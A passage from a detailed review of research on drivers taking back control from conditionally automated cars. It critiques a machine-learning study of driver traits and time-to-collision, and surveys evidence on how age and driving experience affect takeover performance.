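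The order also depends on the method. Distance and age come first and second by both measures, but reckless style drops from third to last and anxious style rises from seventh to third. Liang and colleagues warn that the two orders can differ, because importance measures how much a trait reduces the model's error, while SHAP values measure how far it moves the predictions. A trait that corrects a few large errors can have high importance but leave most predictions almost unchanged. It would be unwise to draw conclusions from the exact order of the six traits below age.

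Importance is also a predictor's share of the model's improvement, however large or small that improvement is. If the whole model accounted for 10% of the differences in minimum TTC, the importance of 0.173 for distance driven would correspond to roughly 1.7% of those differences, not 17%.

### Spare capacity predicted braking but not the margin

Liang and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether knowing a driver's state of mind during a particular takeover improves predictions based on traits. They measured two aspects of that state.

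After each takeover, the Delft researchers measured situation awareness by asking participants how well they had understood the situation, how alert they had been before the request, how much attention they had to spare, and how well they could anticipate the steps needed to regain control. They also recorded where participants looked in the 30 seconds before the request.

Spare capacity is the driver's capability minus the demand of the task. Participants rated five aspects of their capability, such as whether they could change lanes fluently, and three kinds of demand (mental, visual and time pressure). Here the eye tracker recorded the period from the takeover request to the lane change.

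Adding measurements of situation awareness or spare capacity to driver traits did not significantly improve the prediction of minimum TTC. The root mean square error was 1.041 seconds with traits alone, 1.049 with situation awareness added, 1.010 with spare capacity added, and 1.009 with both added, which is about 3% lower than with traits alone.

Situation awareness and spare capacity were more useful for predicting other outcomes. Adding situation awareness to the traits reduced prediction error by 9% for the time drivers took to press the button and by 10% for the time they took to look back at the road. Adding spare capacity reduced the error by 12% for takeover time, 13% for maximum deceleration, 14% for maximum acceleration and 10% for maximum steering angle. Drivers with less spare capacity took longer to act, then braked and steered more sharply.

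Spare capacity is related to how hard drivers brake but not to how close they come to the obstacle. Liang and colleagues suggest that this is because the traits already contain the same information. Another possible explanation is that drivers who feel overstretched act later, which shortens minimum TTC, but also brake harder, which lengthens it. These effects could largely cancel out, in which case minimum TTC would not reflect a difference between drivers that a passenger would notice.

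The braking result also needs some caution because several of the spare-capacity measurements overlap in time with the braking. For example, total time looking at the side mirrors was among the more important inputs for maximum deceleration. A driver who brakes hard and waits for a gap has more time to check the mirrors before changing lanes, so the extra mirror time may be a result of the braking. Drivers also gave their ratings after the takeover, and those who had just braked hard may have concluded from this that the task was demanding.

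Situation awareness before the request does not have this timing problem, at least for the eye-tracking data. It did not improve the prediction of minimum TTC, which agrees with two experiments that Liang and colleagues cite. In the experiment by Jia, Huang and Du, greater awareness did not necessarily improve minimum TTC or the smoothness of the manoeuvre. In the one by Agrawal and Peeta, awareness before the takeover had no significant effect on collision risk.

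### How good would a simple average be?

Liang and colleagues conclude that driver characteristics predominantly determine minimum TTC. However, two other sets of inputs failing to improve on traits does not show that traits themselves predict minimum TTC. The study compared drivers' traits with their awareness and spare capacity, but did not directly include the road situation. Traffic density and n-back level were not inputs, although both significantly affected minimum TTC in the same experiment, according to Liang's thesis.

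The study doesn't include the error of a model with no inputs, which would predict the average minimum TTC for every takeover. That error equals the standard deviation of minimum TTC, and without it, it is unclear whether an error of 1.041 seconds is good or useless. The next table shows how much of the variation the traits would explain for several possible standard deviations.

| Error of the simple average (s) | Error with traits (s) | Variation explained by traits |
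|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1.041 | 2% |
| 1.10 | 1.041 | 10% |
| 1.20 | 1.041 | 25% |
| 1.50 | 1.041 | 52% |

The percentages are values of R², which is one minus the ratio of the squared errors. A difference of a few tenths of a second in the missing figure determines whether the model explains almost none of the variation or half of it.

The companion study gives a reason to expect a low figure. It used CatBoost, a similar boosted-tree program, to predict takeover time, and reported R² as well as the error. With 13 traits as inputs, the root mean square error was 1.303 seconds and R² was 0.0116, so the traits explained about 1% of the variation. These values imply that predicting the average time for every driver would have given an error of about 1.311 seconds, so using the traits reduced the error by less than a hundredth of a second.

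In the main study, the traits-only model of takeover time had almost the same error, 1.308 seconds. The study presents this model as a baseline that spare capacity improves on, so a reader could easily assume that the traits themselves helped predict takeover time.

Driver traits may still predict minimum TTC better than they predict takeover time, because minimum TTC also depends on how a driver brakes and changes lanes, which could be more a matter of habit. The traits would then have to act mainly through the manoeuvre, but in the steering and braking models the spare-capacity inputs accounted for most of the importance. Angry driving style was the only trait in the final braking model, and it had the lowest importance of the eight inputs.

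The companion study also shows that importance can be misleading. In its model of takeover time, which combined the 13 traits with perceived spare capacity, spare capacity had an importance of 64.8 out of 100 and the traits together had the other 35.2. Distance driven ranked highest among the traits, as it did for minimum TTC, with an importance of 11.4. Yet adding all 13 traits to spare capacity raised R² only from 0.132 to 0.137, which was not a significant improvement.

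Perceived spare capacity was a modest predictor too. Liang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.98 between spare capacity and takeover time, but they calculated it from averages after sorting the takeovers into eight bands of spare capacity. Averaging removes most of the differences between individual takeovers. For single takeovers, spare capacity explained 13% of the variation. The straight line through the averages, takeover time = 3.01 − 0.33 × spare capacity, describes the trend well but predicts individual takeovers poorly.

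Traits did better at predicting perceived spare capacity itself. They explained 20% of its variation, traffic density and n-back level explained 18%, and all of these together explained 39%. The inference in the companion study is that traits influence takeover time indirectly, by shaping how drivers judge the situation. This is plausible, but people who rate themselves generously on one questionnaire are likely to do so on the next, which could explain part of the link. Anxious style and trust were the most important traits in this model but had the two lowest importances for minimum TTC.

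### Recognising a driver from their traits

A driver's traits stay the same across their eight or so takeovers, which can make cross-validation misleading. If some of a driver's takeovers are in the training data and others are in the test data, the model can use the traits to identify the driver and predict that driver's usual margin. It would then appear accurate even if the traits had nothing to do with the margin, a problem statisticians call leakage.

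Suppose an experiment has four drivers of different ages, each with a consistent minimum TTC that age does not affect. A decision tree needs only a few splits on age to put each driver in a separate group.

| Driver | Age | Usual minimum TTC (s) | Prediction if the model has seen the driver's other takeovers (s) | Prediction if the driver is new to the model (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
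| B | 31 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| C | 45 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| D | 62 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 1.8 |

If the training data include a driver's other takeovers, the model predicts the remaining one perfectly, and age has an importance of 1 because it is the only input. For a new driver, the tree groups them with the driver closest in age. The average error is then 1.4 seconds, worse than the 1.1 seconds from predicting the average of the other three drivers.

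The eight traits would easily distinguish the drivers in the Delft data, since dividing each trait into just "high" and "low" gives 256 combinations, far more than the number of drivers. If Liang and colleagues assigned takeovers to the ten parts at random, the training data for each tested takeover would usually include at least six others by the same driver.

Liang and colleagues do not say whether they kept each driver's takeovers together when they split the data. The companion study describes a random split, with 80% of the dataset used to build the model and 20% to test it, and does not mention grouping by driver. The main study may have used either method, and the reported numbers would look much the same.

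The possible distortion also depends on how consistent drivers are. If a person's minimum TTC varies as much from one takeover to the next as it does between people, recognising the person helps little with prediction. The companion study's R² of about 1% for takeover time suggests that recognising drivers added almost nothing there, even with a random split. Results for perceived spare capacity are more likely to be inflated, because people tend to answer questionnaires in consistent ways. Liang and colleagues do not report how similar each driver's minimum TTCs were across takeovers, which readers would need to know to judge the distortion for that measure.

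Leakage could also explain why spare capacity added so little to the prediction of minimum TTC. A model that can identify each driver can already predict their usual minimum TTC, including any effect of habitually high or low spare capacity. The additional inputs could then help predict only how a driver's minimum TTC varies from one takeover to the next.

Leakage could also affect the ranking, because traits with many possible values are better at telling drivers apart. Almost every driver can have a different age or annual distance, whereas assistance-system use has only 11 possible answers (0 to 10 times out of 10) and trust, the average of three five-point ratings, has 13. The two traits with the most possible values rank highest and trust ranks lowest. Takeover skill is an exception, since it averages 16 ratings but ranks only fifth, but the pattern is close enough to be a concern. Even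 without leakage, the program can try more splits on a trait with more possible values, so it is more likely to find one that reduces the error by luck.

The existing data could be split again so that all of a driver's takeovers go into the same one of the ten parts, and the model is always tested on drivers it has not seen. A random split is reasonable if the aim is a car that adapts to its regular driver, but such a car could use the driver's previous takeovers directly and would not need their age.

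### Why the p-values are so small

Liang and colleagues report p-values that make the evidence for the eight traits look very strong at first, from about 5 × 10⁻¹² for takeover skill down to 4 × 10⁻⁴¹ for distance driven. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no relationship. These values are that small even after a Bonferroni correction, which makes p-values larger to allow for the number of tests.

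P-values this small cannot reflect the evidence from 57 people. A correlation across 57 drivers would have to be about 0.98 to have a p-value of 4 × 10⁻⁴¹. Distance driven would then predict each driver's average minimum TTC almost perfectly, and most of the model's error would come from variation within drivers. Nothing else in the study suggests a relationship that strong, and the drivers with low annual distances did not all differ in the same direction.

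The likely source is the repetition of the cross-validation, although Liang and colleagues do not describe the test in enough detail to be certain. The 100 repetitions produce 100 estimates of each model's error. A standard test treats these estimates as independent, but they are not, because every repetition reuses the same 466 takeovers.

Suppose that including a trait reduces the error by 0.01 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between repetitions. After 100 repetitions, the average is 2 standard errors from zero, which is just significant at the 5% level. After 10,000 repetitions, it is 20 standard errors from zero and the p-value is tiny. The p-value shrinks only because the computer ran for longer, without any new information about drivers.

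Repeating cross-validation is still worthwhile because it shows that a result does not depend on one lucky division of the data, but it cannot show that the result would hold in another group of drivers. The relevant sample size for that is the number of drivers, and a test would have to treat each driver's takeovers as one cluster.

The same criticism applies, less strongly, to nonsignificant results. Liang and colleagues report an adjusted p-value of 1.00 for the improvement from spare capacity, which does not establish that spare capacity has no effect on minimum TTC. The error fell by 3%, and an experiment with several hundred drivers might find that the reduction was real.

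### Age, experience and cause

People who have been driving for longer tend to be older. The companion study measured the overlap between traits with the variance inflation factor, which shows how well the other traits predict a given one. It was 22.67 for age and 24.60 for years of driving, so the other traits accounted for about 96% of the variation in each.

For this reason the companion study dropped years of driving. The main study kept it among the 14 candidates, but only age is in the final eight. When two inputs carry nearly the same information, chance variation in the data can decide which one the trees use, and the importance is credited to that one. The 0.154 for age could therefore partly, or even mostly, reflect decades of driving experience. Liang and colleagues call age and distance driven proxies for experience. But the distance question covers only the past 12 months, so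 it can't distinguish a retired lorry driver who now rarely drives from a new driver who also drives little.

SHAP values show how the model arrived at its predictions, but a model can predict well from a trait that has no influence of its own. The SHAP values for age would be just as positive whether older drivers had longer margins because they brake earlier or because the older people who volunteer for simulator experiments happen to be unusually fit and confident.

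SHAP values also do not show what would happen if a driver's traits or habits changed. A driver who never uses adaptive cruise control might have a SHAP value of +0.2 seconds for assistance-system use. A regular user would not necessarily gain 0.2 seconds by switching the system off for a year, because the two drivers may differ in many other ways, including the kind of car they own. Performance in the takeovers may have influenced trust rather than the reverse, since participants rated their trust after nine takeovers and those who had managed comfortably had reason to rate it highly.

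### What the other two models add

Liang and colleagues repeated their comparisons with two other tree-based methods. LightGBM is another boosting program. A random forest builds many trees independently, each on a random sample of the data, and averages their predictions. The root mean square errors for minimum TTC, in seconds, were:

| Inputs | XGBoost | LightGBM | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
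| Traits | 1.041 | 1.034 | 1.035 |
| Traits and situation awareness | 1.049 | 1.074 | 1.018 |
| Traits and spare capacity | 1.010 | 0.998 | 1.062 |
| All three | 1.009 | 1.001 | 1.067 |

With traits alone, the three methods' errors differ by no more than a hundredth of a second, so the 1.041 seconds is not peculiar to XGBoost. In all three methods, the other inputs change the error by at most about 4%.

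Adding spare capacity as an input made the two boosting programs slightly more accurate at predicting minimum TTC and the random forest slightly less accurate. Adding situation awareness had the opposite effect. Liang and colleagues describe the patterns as consistent across models. That is fair for braking, where spare capacity reduced the error by 13% or 14% in all three models, but the changes for minimum TTC are small and inconsistent enough to be noise.

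The agreement between the three methods cannot reveal a fault in their data, because all three used the same takeovers and questionnaires. If the cross-validation allowed one model to recognise individual drivers, it allowed the others to do so too. Three models that predicted no better than the simple average would also agree closely, each with an error near the standard deviation. The comparison covers only the size of the errors. Liang and colleagues do not report feature importances from LightGBM or the random forest, so the order of the eight traits comes from XGBoost alone.

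## Driver age

In the Delft ranking, greater age went with a longer minimum time-to-collision (TTC) after a takeover request, although older drivers' slower reactions would be expected to bring them closer to the obstacle. An earlier experiment designed to compare age groups had the same result. In other studies, older drivers took over later, steered less steadily and crashed more often. The studies used different tasks, time budgets and measures, so their findings conflict less than they seem to.

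### Equal takeover times, longer margins

*The influence of age on the take-over of vehicle control* (Körber, Gold and colleagues, 2016) compared 36 drivers aged 19 to 28 with 36 aged 60 to 79. The car drove itself along a six-lane motorway at 120 km/h until an obstacle blocked the road 233 metres ahead, which gave the driver the usual 7 seconds to respond. Each participant went through this three times, with no, medium and dense traffic. Some drivers in each age group played Twenty Questions, a spoken guessing game, while the car drove, and the others had no task.

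The older drivers took over as fast as the younger ones. They braked more often and harder, and had a longer minimum time-to-collision.

Equal takeover times in a sample of this size don't rule out a modest difference between age groups. If takeover times in every group varied as much as those of the young drivers with no task in medium traffic (a standard deviation of 1.44 seconds), the difference between two groups of 36 people at one traffic density would have to be about 0.7 seconds to reach significance. Averaging each person's three takeovers lowers that threshold somewhat, but the study could still miss a real delay of two or three tenths of a second.

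In the experiment, Körber and colleagues also found that traffic and the guessing game made takeovers slower and worse to the same degree in both age groups. A larger effect on older drivers had seemed likely, because dividing attention gets harder with age and a driver interrupted mid-game in dense traffic has to drop one task, take in several vehicles and choose a manoeuvre.

One explanation is that the slowing seen in laboratory tests may be too small to matter in a natural task such as taking over a car. *Investigating the effects of age and disengagement in driving* (Li, Blythe and colleagues, 2019) attributes this explanation to the 2016 study. Laboratory figures make it plausible. *Age-related effects of executive function on takeover performance in automated driving* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2022, a different team from Peng, Chen and Chen, who studied visibility and headway) reports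 computer tests of 35 drivers under 35 and 35 over 65 in Tsukuba, Japan. On average, the older group answered 124 milliseconds later in the 2-back test and 185 milliseconds later when they had to switch between two rules. A car at 120 km/h covers about 6 metres in 185 milliseconds, and a driver who only steers would lose less than 0.2 seconds of TTC. A takeover involves several mental steps, so such delays may add up, but they are small compared with the differences between drivers of the same age.

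### Brake first, then change lanes

Small delays might explain why older drivers do no worse, but not why they would do better. The usual explanation for better performance is that older drivers compensate for slower thinking by changing the order in which they do things.

On hearing the request, the driver brakes before deciding where to go. Braking requires no knowledge of the next lane, so someone who needs longer to read the traffic can still do it at once. The car then approaches the obstacle more slowly, which gives the driver more time to check the mirrors and find a gap before changing lanes at a lower speed. In the worked example of the two drivers at 100 km/h, two seconds of braking more than made up for acting a second later, so a moderately slow driver can end up with a longer minimum time-to-collision than a faster one.

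Takeover time can also miss slow decisions when drivers brake first, because it ends as soon as they press the brake. They can choose a lane afterwards, whereas drivers who change lanes without braking first must choose before the takeover time ends. The older drivers in the 2016 experiment may therefore have needed longer to decide than the younger drivers, even though their takeover times matched.

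Older people also tend to drive cautiously without automation. In *Simulated driving behavior over the adult age span* (2025), a simulator study of manual driving, older adults often drove more slowly, began decelerating earlier before junctions, stopped further back and waited longer before moving off, especially when distracted. Several drivers said in a questionnaire that they drove cautiously to make up for slower processing.

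A conditionally automated car sets the speed and following distance until the takeover request, so the driver cannot take these precautions. Bruder, Schwindt and colleagues warn in *HMI Anforderungen für den automatisierten Individualverkehr*, a Technical University of Darmstadt report on older users of automated cars, that older drivers' compensation strategies could even impair their takeovers. This might happen when a driver who normally slows down well before any difficulty suddenly faces a blocked lane at full motorway speed.

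A comparison of age groups also cannot establish that older drivers brake to compensate for slower thinking. They may brake out of general caution, or because they learned to drive that way decades ago. If they are compensating, the slowest thinkers should brake most, and testing this would require measuring mental speed and braking in the same people. Peng and colleagues found no significant correlation between mental test scores and TTC, but this does little to settle the question because successful compensation would leave slow and quick thinkers with similar TTC.

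### The older drivers also drove more

The older and younger groups in the 2016 experiment also differed in how much they drove. Of the 36 older drivers, 25 drove over 10,000 km a year, compared with 6 of the 36 younger drivers. The older group's longer margins might therefore be due to driving more rather than to age.

Splitting the sample by distance driven would make the age comparison fairer, but the comparison would be weak because few older drivers drove less than 10,000 km (11, compared with 30 younger drivers) and few younger drivers drove more (6, compared with 25 older drivers). The age groups cannot be matched on years of driving, because the younger drivers are too young to have forty years of experience.

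Two later experiments allow a rough check of whether driving distance explains the 2016 result. In Tsukuba, the age groups did not differ significantly in how far they drove or in their margins, as expected if distance were the explanation. In the experiment by Li and colleagues at Newcastle University, however, 23 of 39 older drivers covered more than 6,000 miles a year (about 9,700 km), against 9 of 37 younger ones, yet the older group had no overall advantage. The Delft model adds little support for the distance explanation, because drivers with low annual distances had both long and short margins.

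The older drivers in the 2016 experiment braked more, and braking lengthens minimum TTC. The experiment can't separate ageing from practice as the reason they learned to brake, but this confound affects the cause of the braking more than its effect on minimum TTC.

### Newcastle: a delay that appeared after reading

Li and colleagues tested 37 younger drivers, aged 20 to 35, and 39 older drivers, aged 60 to 81 (mean 71), in a fixed simulator. Each drove on either a city road at 30 mph or a motorway at 60 mph, with no traffic except a stationary car in the lane ahead. After one minute of automated driving, a voice and a text message asked the driver to take over, 20 seconds before the car would have hit the stationary one.

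Each participant completed two drives. They watched the road on one and read aloud on the other from a tablet mounted 45 degrees to the left, so that they faced away from the road. The researchers told them to take control promptly when they noticed the takeover request.

The researchers measured time-to-collision (TTC) at the moment when the car had moved far enough sideways to clear the obstacle. They call this the minimum TTC, and for most drivers it will be the lowest value. They also recorded when each driver switched on the indicator, as a sign that the driver had decided to change lanes. The table gives the mean times in seconds.

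| Group and activity | Takeover time | Time to indicator | Minimum TTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, watching the road | 2.60 | 6.58 | 10.53 |
| Younger, reading aloud | 3.10 | 7.41 | 10.14 |
| Older, watching the road | 2.35 | 6.56 | 11.96 |
| Older, reading aloud | 4.47 | 10.09 | 8.68 |

Older and younger drivers both averaged a minimum TTC of 10.3 seconds, with no significant overall effect of age (p = 0.991). Older drivers' minimum TTC was 1.4 seconds longer than younger drivers' when they had been watching the road but 1.5 seconds shorter when they had been reading, so the differences roughly cancelled out in the overall averages.

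The statistical evidence for this reversal is weak on its own (p = 0.048). The analysis ran seven tests on each of six outcomes, and about two of 42 tests would fall below 0.05 by chance. The same pattern is much better supported for takeover time and indicator time (p < 0.001 for both), and the changes in indicator time and minimum TTC are consistent with each other. Reading delayed older drivers' indicator use by 3.5 seconds and cut their minimum TTC by 3.3 seconds. For younger drivers, the changes were 0.8 and 0.4 seconds.

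Li and colleagues suggest that the extra time older drivers took compensated for the effects of age, so that their margins matched those of younger drivers. Taking longer can improve a decision, but it also uses up TTC unless the driver slows down, so something else must have offset the delay, probably braking or a quicker sideways movement. Older drivers did reach higher peak accelerations (2.95 against 2.26 m/s², p = 0.023), but this measure combines braking, speeding up and cornering, so it doesn't show which was responsible. Their steering also varied more (standard deviation 8.5 against 5.2 degrees).

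With 20 seconds available, nobody crashed, and only one takeover had a TTC below 1.5 seconds, by an older driver who had been reading on the city road. The mean margin of 8.7 seconds is well above any threshold for a risky takeover, so the practical question is whether the delay after reading would persist with a shorter warning. If older drivers still acted 1.4 seconds later than younger ones when they had only 7 seconds, they would need to brake a good deal to match the younger drivers' minimum TTC.

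### Takeover time across many experiments

Older drivers in the Newcastle study took over control about half a second later than younger drivers on average (3.38 versus 2.84 seconds), whereas older drivers in the 2016 experiment were no slower than younger ones. Earlier experiments had also mostly found no difference. Li and colleagues suggest that their larger and older sample and the 20-second time budget may explain why their result differed. They think older people can take their time and stay accurate when a task is easy, but have to act as fast as younger people when it is hard, and so make more mistakes.

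The 129-study meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age on takeover time. Six experiments compared age groups directly and together showed no clear effect, although in five of them the groups' mean ages were at least 26 years apart. Across 485 experimental conditions from different studies, older samples had somewhat longer takeover times (r = 0.22). When the researchers combined both kinds of evidence in one statistical model, age was not a significant predictor and they left it out.

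The correlation of 0.22 probably reflects differences between the experiments more than differences between drivers. In the same data, studies with older participants tended to use less urgent situations, and people of any age take longer when they have more time. The six direct comparisons avoid this problem, but with so few, the test that Zhang and colleagues used could produce a significant result only if all six pointed in the same direction. The meta-analysis is good evidence against a large, universal delay, but it does not rule out a delay that occurs only after certain tasks, which the Newcastle results suggest. It also does not cover minimum TTC.

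More recent work has not resolved the matter. A 2026 review by Liang and colleagues cites one study in which older drivers needed more time and another that found no difference.

### Four seconds to avoid a truck

Peng and colleagues made the takeover much more urgent. Participants used a desktop simulator of a car driving itself at 90 km/h behind another vehicle. That vehicle changed lanes and revealed a stationary truck 100 metres ahead, and a voice told the driver to take over 4 seconds before the car would hit it. Cars were passing in the next lane, 50 metres apart. Participants completed one drive with no other task and another while listening to letters and pressing a button when they heard the target.

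TTC at the moment of the lane change averaged about 1 second. It did not differ significantly between the age groups (p = 0.347), and neither did the effect of the listening task on it (p = 0.194). At one point, the paper's discussion refers to a significant age difference in TTC, but the analysis contradicts this. The researchers replaced outlying values with less extreme ones, which may have raised some of the lowest TTCs.

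Older drivers again steered less steadily (p = 0.002). They were also less likely to press the accelerator after the request. When they had been doing the listening task, 6 of the 35 older drivers pressed it, compared with 15 of the 35 younger drivers. This fits the view that older drivers are more cautious, although they did not have a reliably longer margin here.

The researchers also explored how takeover performance was related to executive function. Psychologists use this term for the mental processes that control attention and action. The tests covered three of them:

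- *Updating* means replacing old information in working memory with new, as in the n-back test.
- *Inhibition* means holding back an automatic response. Participants pressed a left or right button according to the colour of a circle while ignoring the side on which it appeared.
- *Shifting* means switching between tasks. Participants judged whether a digit was above 5 or whether it was odd, depending on the frame around it.

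Drivers with weaker updating steered less steadily when they had no task (r = 0.26), and drivers with weaker shifting steered less steadily after the listening task (r = −0.29, where a higher score means better shifting). The two correlations account for 7% and 8% of the variance in steering, respectively. Peng and colleagues tested five scores against two driving measures on two drives, so on average one of the 20 correlations would be significant by chance.

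A bigger difficulty is that these correlations pool both age groups. The older group scored lower on several mental tests and also steered less steadily, so any ability that declines with age, such as eyesight or arm strength, would show a similar correlation. Calculating the correlations within each age group would help separate executive function from everything else that changes over forty years.

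### Working memory and crashes

Later studies offer somewhat stronger evidence that mental abilities matter, though this evidence doesn't come from minimum TTC. *Highly automated driving* (2025) examined collisions during takeovers by 113 drivers aged 20 to 60. Working memory was the most important of the abilities tested, followed by hand-eye coordination and driving experience. Oddly, drivers with stronger inhibition were more likely to crash. Because no driver was over 60, the study cannot show how much of any age difference comes from declining memory.

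*The Impact of Working Memory Capacity on Takeover Performance Among Older Drivers* (2026) reports that older drivers with low working-memory capacity did worse after taking over. But the experiment had only 24 participants, including some younger drivers for comparison, and it concerned Level 2 rather than Level 3 cars.

Other results showing worse performance by older drivers also concern measures other than minimum time-to-collision. *Driving Behavior during Takeover Request of Autonomous Vehicle* cites an experiment by Peng and Iwaki in which older drivers crashed more often and kept their lane position less steadily. According to *Learning From Drivers*, Gasne and colleagues found that older drivers had longer reaction times and drove less stably after the takeover. *Exploring the effect of driver drowsiness on takeover performance during automated driving*, a review of 29 articles,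 reports that older drivers performed worse, for example by steering later, but that younger drivers were more prone to become drowsy while the car drove.

A group of drivers can crash more often and still have a normal average minimum TTC. If older drivers vary more, some will brake early and keep a long minimum TTC while others react too late, and the two can cancel out in the mean. Older drivers' takeover times did vary more in the Newcastle data, with a standard deviation of 1.71 seconds across both drives, compared with 0.86 seconds for younger drivers. A study that reports only group means of minimum TTC could therefore miss the older drivers most at risk.

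### Why the margins differ between experiments

The time budget determines how much a driver can achieve by braking first. The table shows the steady deceleration needed to stop the car just short of the obstacle if the driver starts braking 3 seconds after the request.

| Experiment | Speed (km/h) | Time budget (s) | Deceleration needed (m/s²) | Older drivers' margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 90 | 4 | 12.5 | No reliable difference |
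| Körber and colleagues | 120 | 7 | 4.2 | Longer |
| Li and colleagues | 48 or 97 | 20 | 0.4 or 0.8 | Longer after watching, shorter after reading |

With a 4-second budget, a driver who starts braking after 3 seconds can't stop in time, because stopping would require a deceleration of 12.5 m/s², which is beyond the grip of ordinary tyres. Braking also makes the lane change harder, since the driver must then join faster traffic through gaps of about two seconds. With 7 seconds, firm braking can stop the car, so it gives the driver time to decide. With 20 seconds and an empty road, the driver has little need to brake, and the margin depends mostly on when they change lanes.

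This would explain why the clearest advantage for older drivers appeared at 7 seconds, but the three experiments differ in many other ways. Clark and Feng (2017) varied the time budget within a single experiment. According to Li and colleagues, older drivers in that experiment responded faster when they had 7.5 seconds than when they had 4.5, while younger drivers did not. So extra time seems to help older drivers in particular, at least up to a point.

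The non-driving task probably matters as much as the time budget. The two spoken tasks, Twenty Questions and the letter test, did not reduce older drivers' margins more than younger drivers', but reading from a tablet did. A person playing a guessing game can glance at the road and may already know that the left lane is clear, whereas a person looking at a tablet has to check after the request. The 2016 finding that a task affects both age groups equally may therefore hold only for tasks that leave the eyes free. That would limit its relevance to Level 3 cars, since watching films and using phones are among their main attractions.

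Much of the remaining disagreement arises because studies use different measures. In the Newcastle and Tsukuba studies, older drivers steered less steadily than younger ones but had about the same average minimum TTC. Minimum TTC hardly reflects steering accuracy, so the same driver can do worse on one measure and as well or better on the other.

### Which older people volunteer

All three experiments recruited people fit enough to take part. The Newcastle participants had to be active drivers, and many came from an organised group of older volunteers. The Tsukuba participants had to be in normal health. Many people whose sight, memory or movement has declined badly have already given up driving. Simulators also make older people sick more often than younger people, which may discourage frailer volunteers.

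Even cognitively healthy older adults differ in how they drive. *Conditionally Automated Vehicles and Cognitive Challenges* (Hajian, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used a clustering program to sort 17 of them into "safe" and "less safe" drivers by reaction time, steering, acceleration and lane position. The split is suggestive, but a clustering program set to produce two groups will usually do so even if drivers differ only by degree. In another experiment, cited in the Tsukuba paper, Li's team compared older people in different age bands and concluded that researchers should not treat them as a uniform group.

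There is still too little evidence to say whether mild cognitive impairment makes takeovers much worse. *Conditionally Automated Vehicle Driving Performance Across Different Cognitive Groups* (Hajian, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared 10 older adults with normal cognition, 10 who felt that their memory or thinking had declined, and 7 with mild impairment or very mild dementia. Each did four takeovers. The groups did not differ significantly in reaction time, steering or lane position, but with only 7 people in the most impaired group, only a very large difference would have shown up. The researchers did not analyse minimum TTC.

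The studies include almost no very old drivers. The oldest participant was 79 in the 2016 experiment and 81 in Newcastle, and Zhang and colleagues recommend that future studies include people over 80. For now, the finding that older drivers can keep a longer margin applies to active drivers in their sixties and seventies who had 7 seconds to take over and had not been looking at a screen.

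## Driving experience and use of assistance systems

Driving experience could explain some of the apparent effect of age, but researchers use "experience" to mean at least four different things, and a driver can have much of one kind and none of another.

- *Years licensed* shows how long ago someone started driving, but not how much they have driven since.
- *Distance driven*, usually in the past year, shows how much recent practice they have had.
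- *Practice with takeovers* is the number of takeover requests they have already dealt with, often within the same experiment.
- *Assistance-system use* is how often they use functions such as adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and keeps a set gap to the car ahead.

A taxi driver with an old car may cover 60,000 km a year without ever having used adaptive cruise control or received a takeover request.

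Liang and colleagues use "accumulated driving distance" to mean distance driven in the past 12 months, although the term suggests a lifetime total. Participants in the Delft study had driven an average of 5,841 km in that period (SD 6,936 km, range 0 to 30,000 km). They had between 1 and 55 years of driving experience and drove on about two days a week. An "inexperienced" driver in this study is therefore someone who had driven little recently.

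### How driving more could lengthen the margin

Experience might help drivers recognise danger sooner. Wright, Samuel and colleagues (2016), in *Experienced drivers are quicker to achieve situation awareness than inexperienced drivers*, tested this for takeovers from Level 3 automation. McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Computational Simulations of Behavior During Automated Driving Takeovers*, their review of takeover experiments and driver models, report that drivers aged 25 to 59 spotted more hazards than drivers aged 18 to 22, and did so with less time available. Earlier work had found that young drivers who were busy with another task needed at least 8 seconds to understand the situation as well as someone who had been driving throughout, so with a 7-second time budget they would reach the obstacle before then.

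If experienced drivers need less time to understand the scene, they can choose a manoeuvre earlier. At constant speed, each second saved before leaving the lane adds a second to minimum TTC. But the two groups differed in age as well as experience. Awareness before the request also did not improve the prediction of minimum TTC in the Delft study, so better hazard perception may not increase minimum TTC.

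Experienced drivers scan the road more efficiently in manual driving, which could also help them during a takeover, when drivers look mainly at the road ahead and often neglect the mirrors. A driver who checks the left-hand mirror straight away learns whether the next lane is free sooner than one who looks only at the obstacle, and so has more time to change lanes or brake.

Skill in controlling the car is harder to connect with minimum TTC, because smoother driving can shorten it. In *Once a driver, always a driver*, De Winter, Verschoor and colleagues (2024) tested 38 Porsche employees aged 40 or under in a moving simulator and scored their driving experience from a questionnaire. The more experienced drivers took longer to change lanes, both in ordinary manual driving and after a takeover request. The researchers think these drivers were better at handling the simulated sports car, which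 responded sharply to the wheel, whereas novices steered too abruptly.

If neither brakes, a driver who starts changing lanes at the same moment as a novice but takes a second longer will have a minimum TTC one second shorter. In the manual drives, the experienced drivers also began their lane changes earlier, which would lengthen minimum TTC. Experience may therefore change how drivers carry out a takeover without changing minimum TTC much.

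### Novices and experienced drivers compared

The most direct comparison of novice and experienced drivers found no difference in minimum TTC. In *Are novice drivers competent to take over control*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) tested 24 novice and 24 experienced drivers in a simulator, with time budgets of 5 and 7 seconds. The groups also did not differ significantly in takeover time or in how long they took to switch off the automation.

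The novices' evasive manoeuvres were much less steady than those of the experienced drivers, mainly in speed control. De Winter and colleagues, describing the same experiment, add that the experienced drivers had lower peak deceleration. The novices seem to have braked harder and ended up with about the same minimum TTC. This would make minimum TTC a poor measure of what experience adds, because it does not reflect a difference in braking that a passenger would notice.

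If minimum TTC varied between drivers with a standard deviation of 1 second, the group averages in a sample of 48 would have to differ by nearly 0.6 seconds to reach significance. Chen and colleagues therefore have good evidence against a very large advantage for experienced drivers, but they could have missed a smaller, still useful advantage of a quarter of a second.

Their experiment also included a visual search task, which made experienced drivers' takeovers considerably less stable. It had no such effect on novices, who were unsteady even without it. After looking away from the road, experienced drivers were no steadier than novices. Level 3 cars are meant to let drivers look away, so years of manual driving may help least when drivers use these cars as intended.

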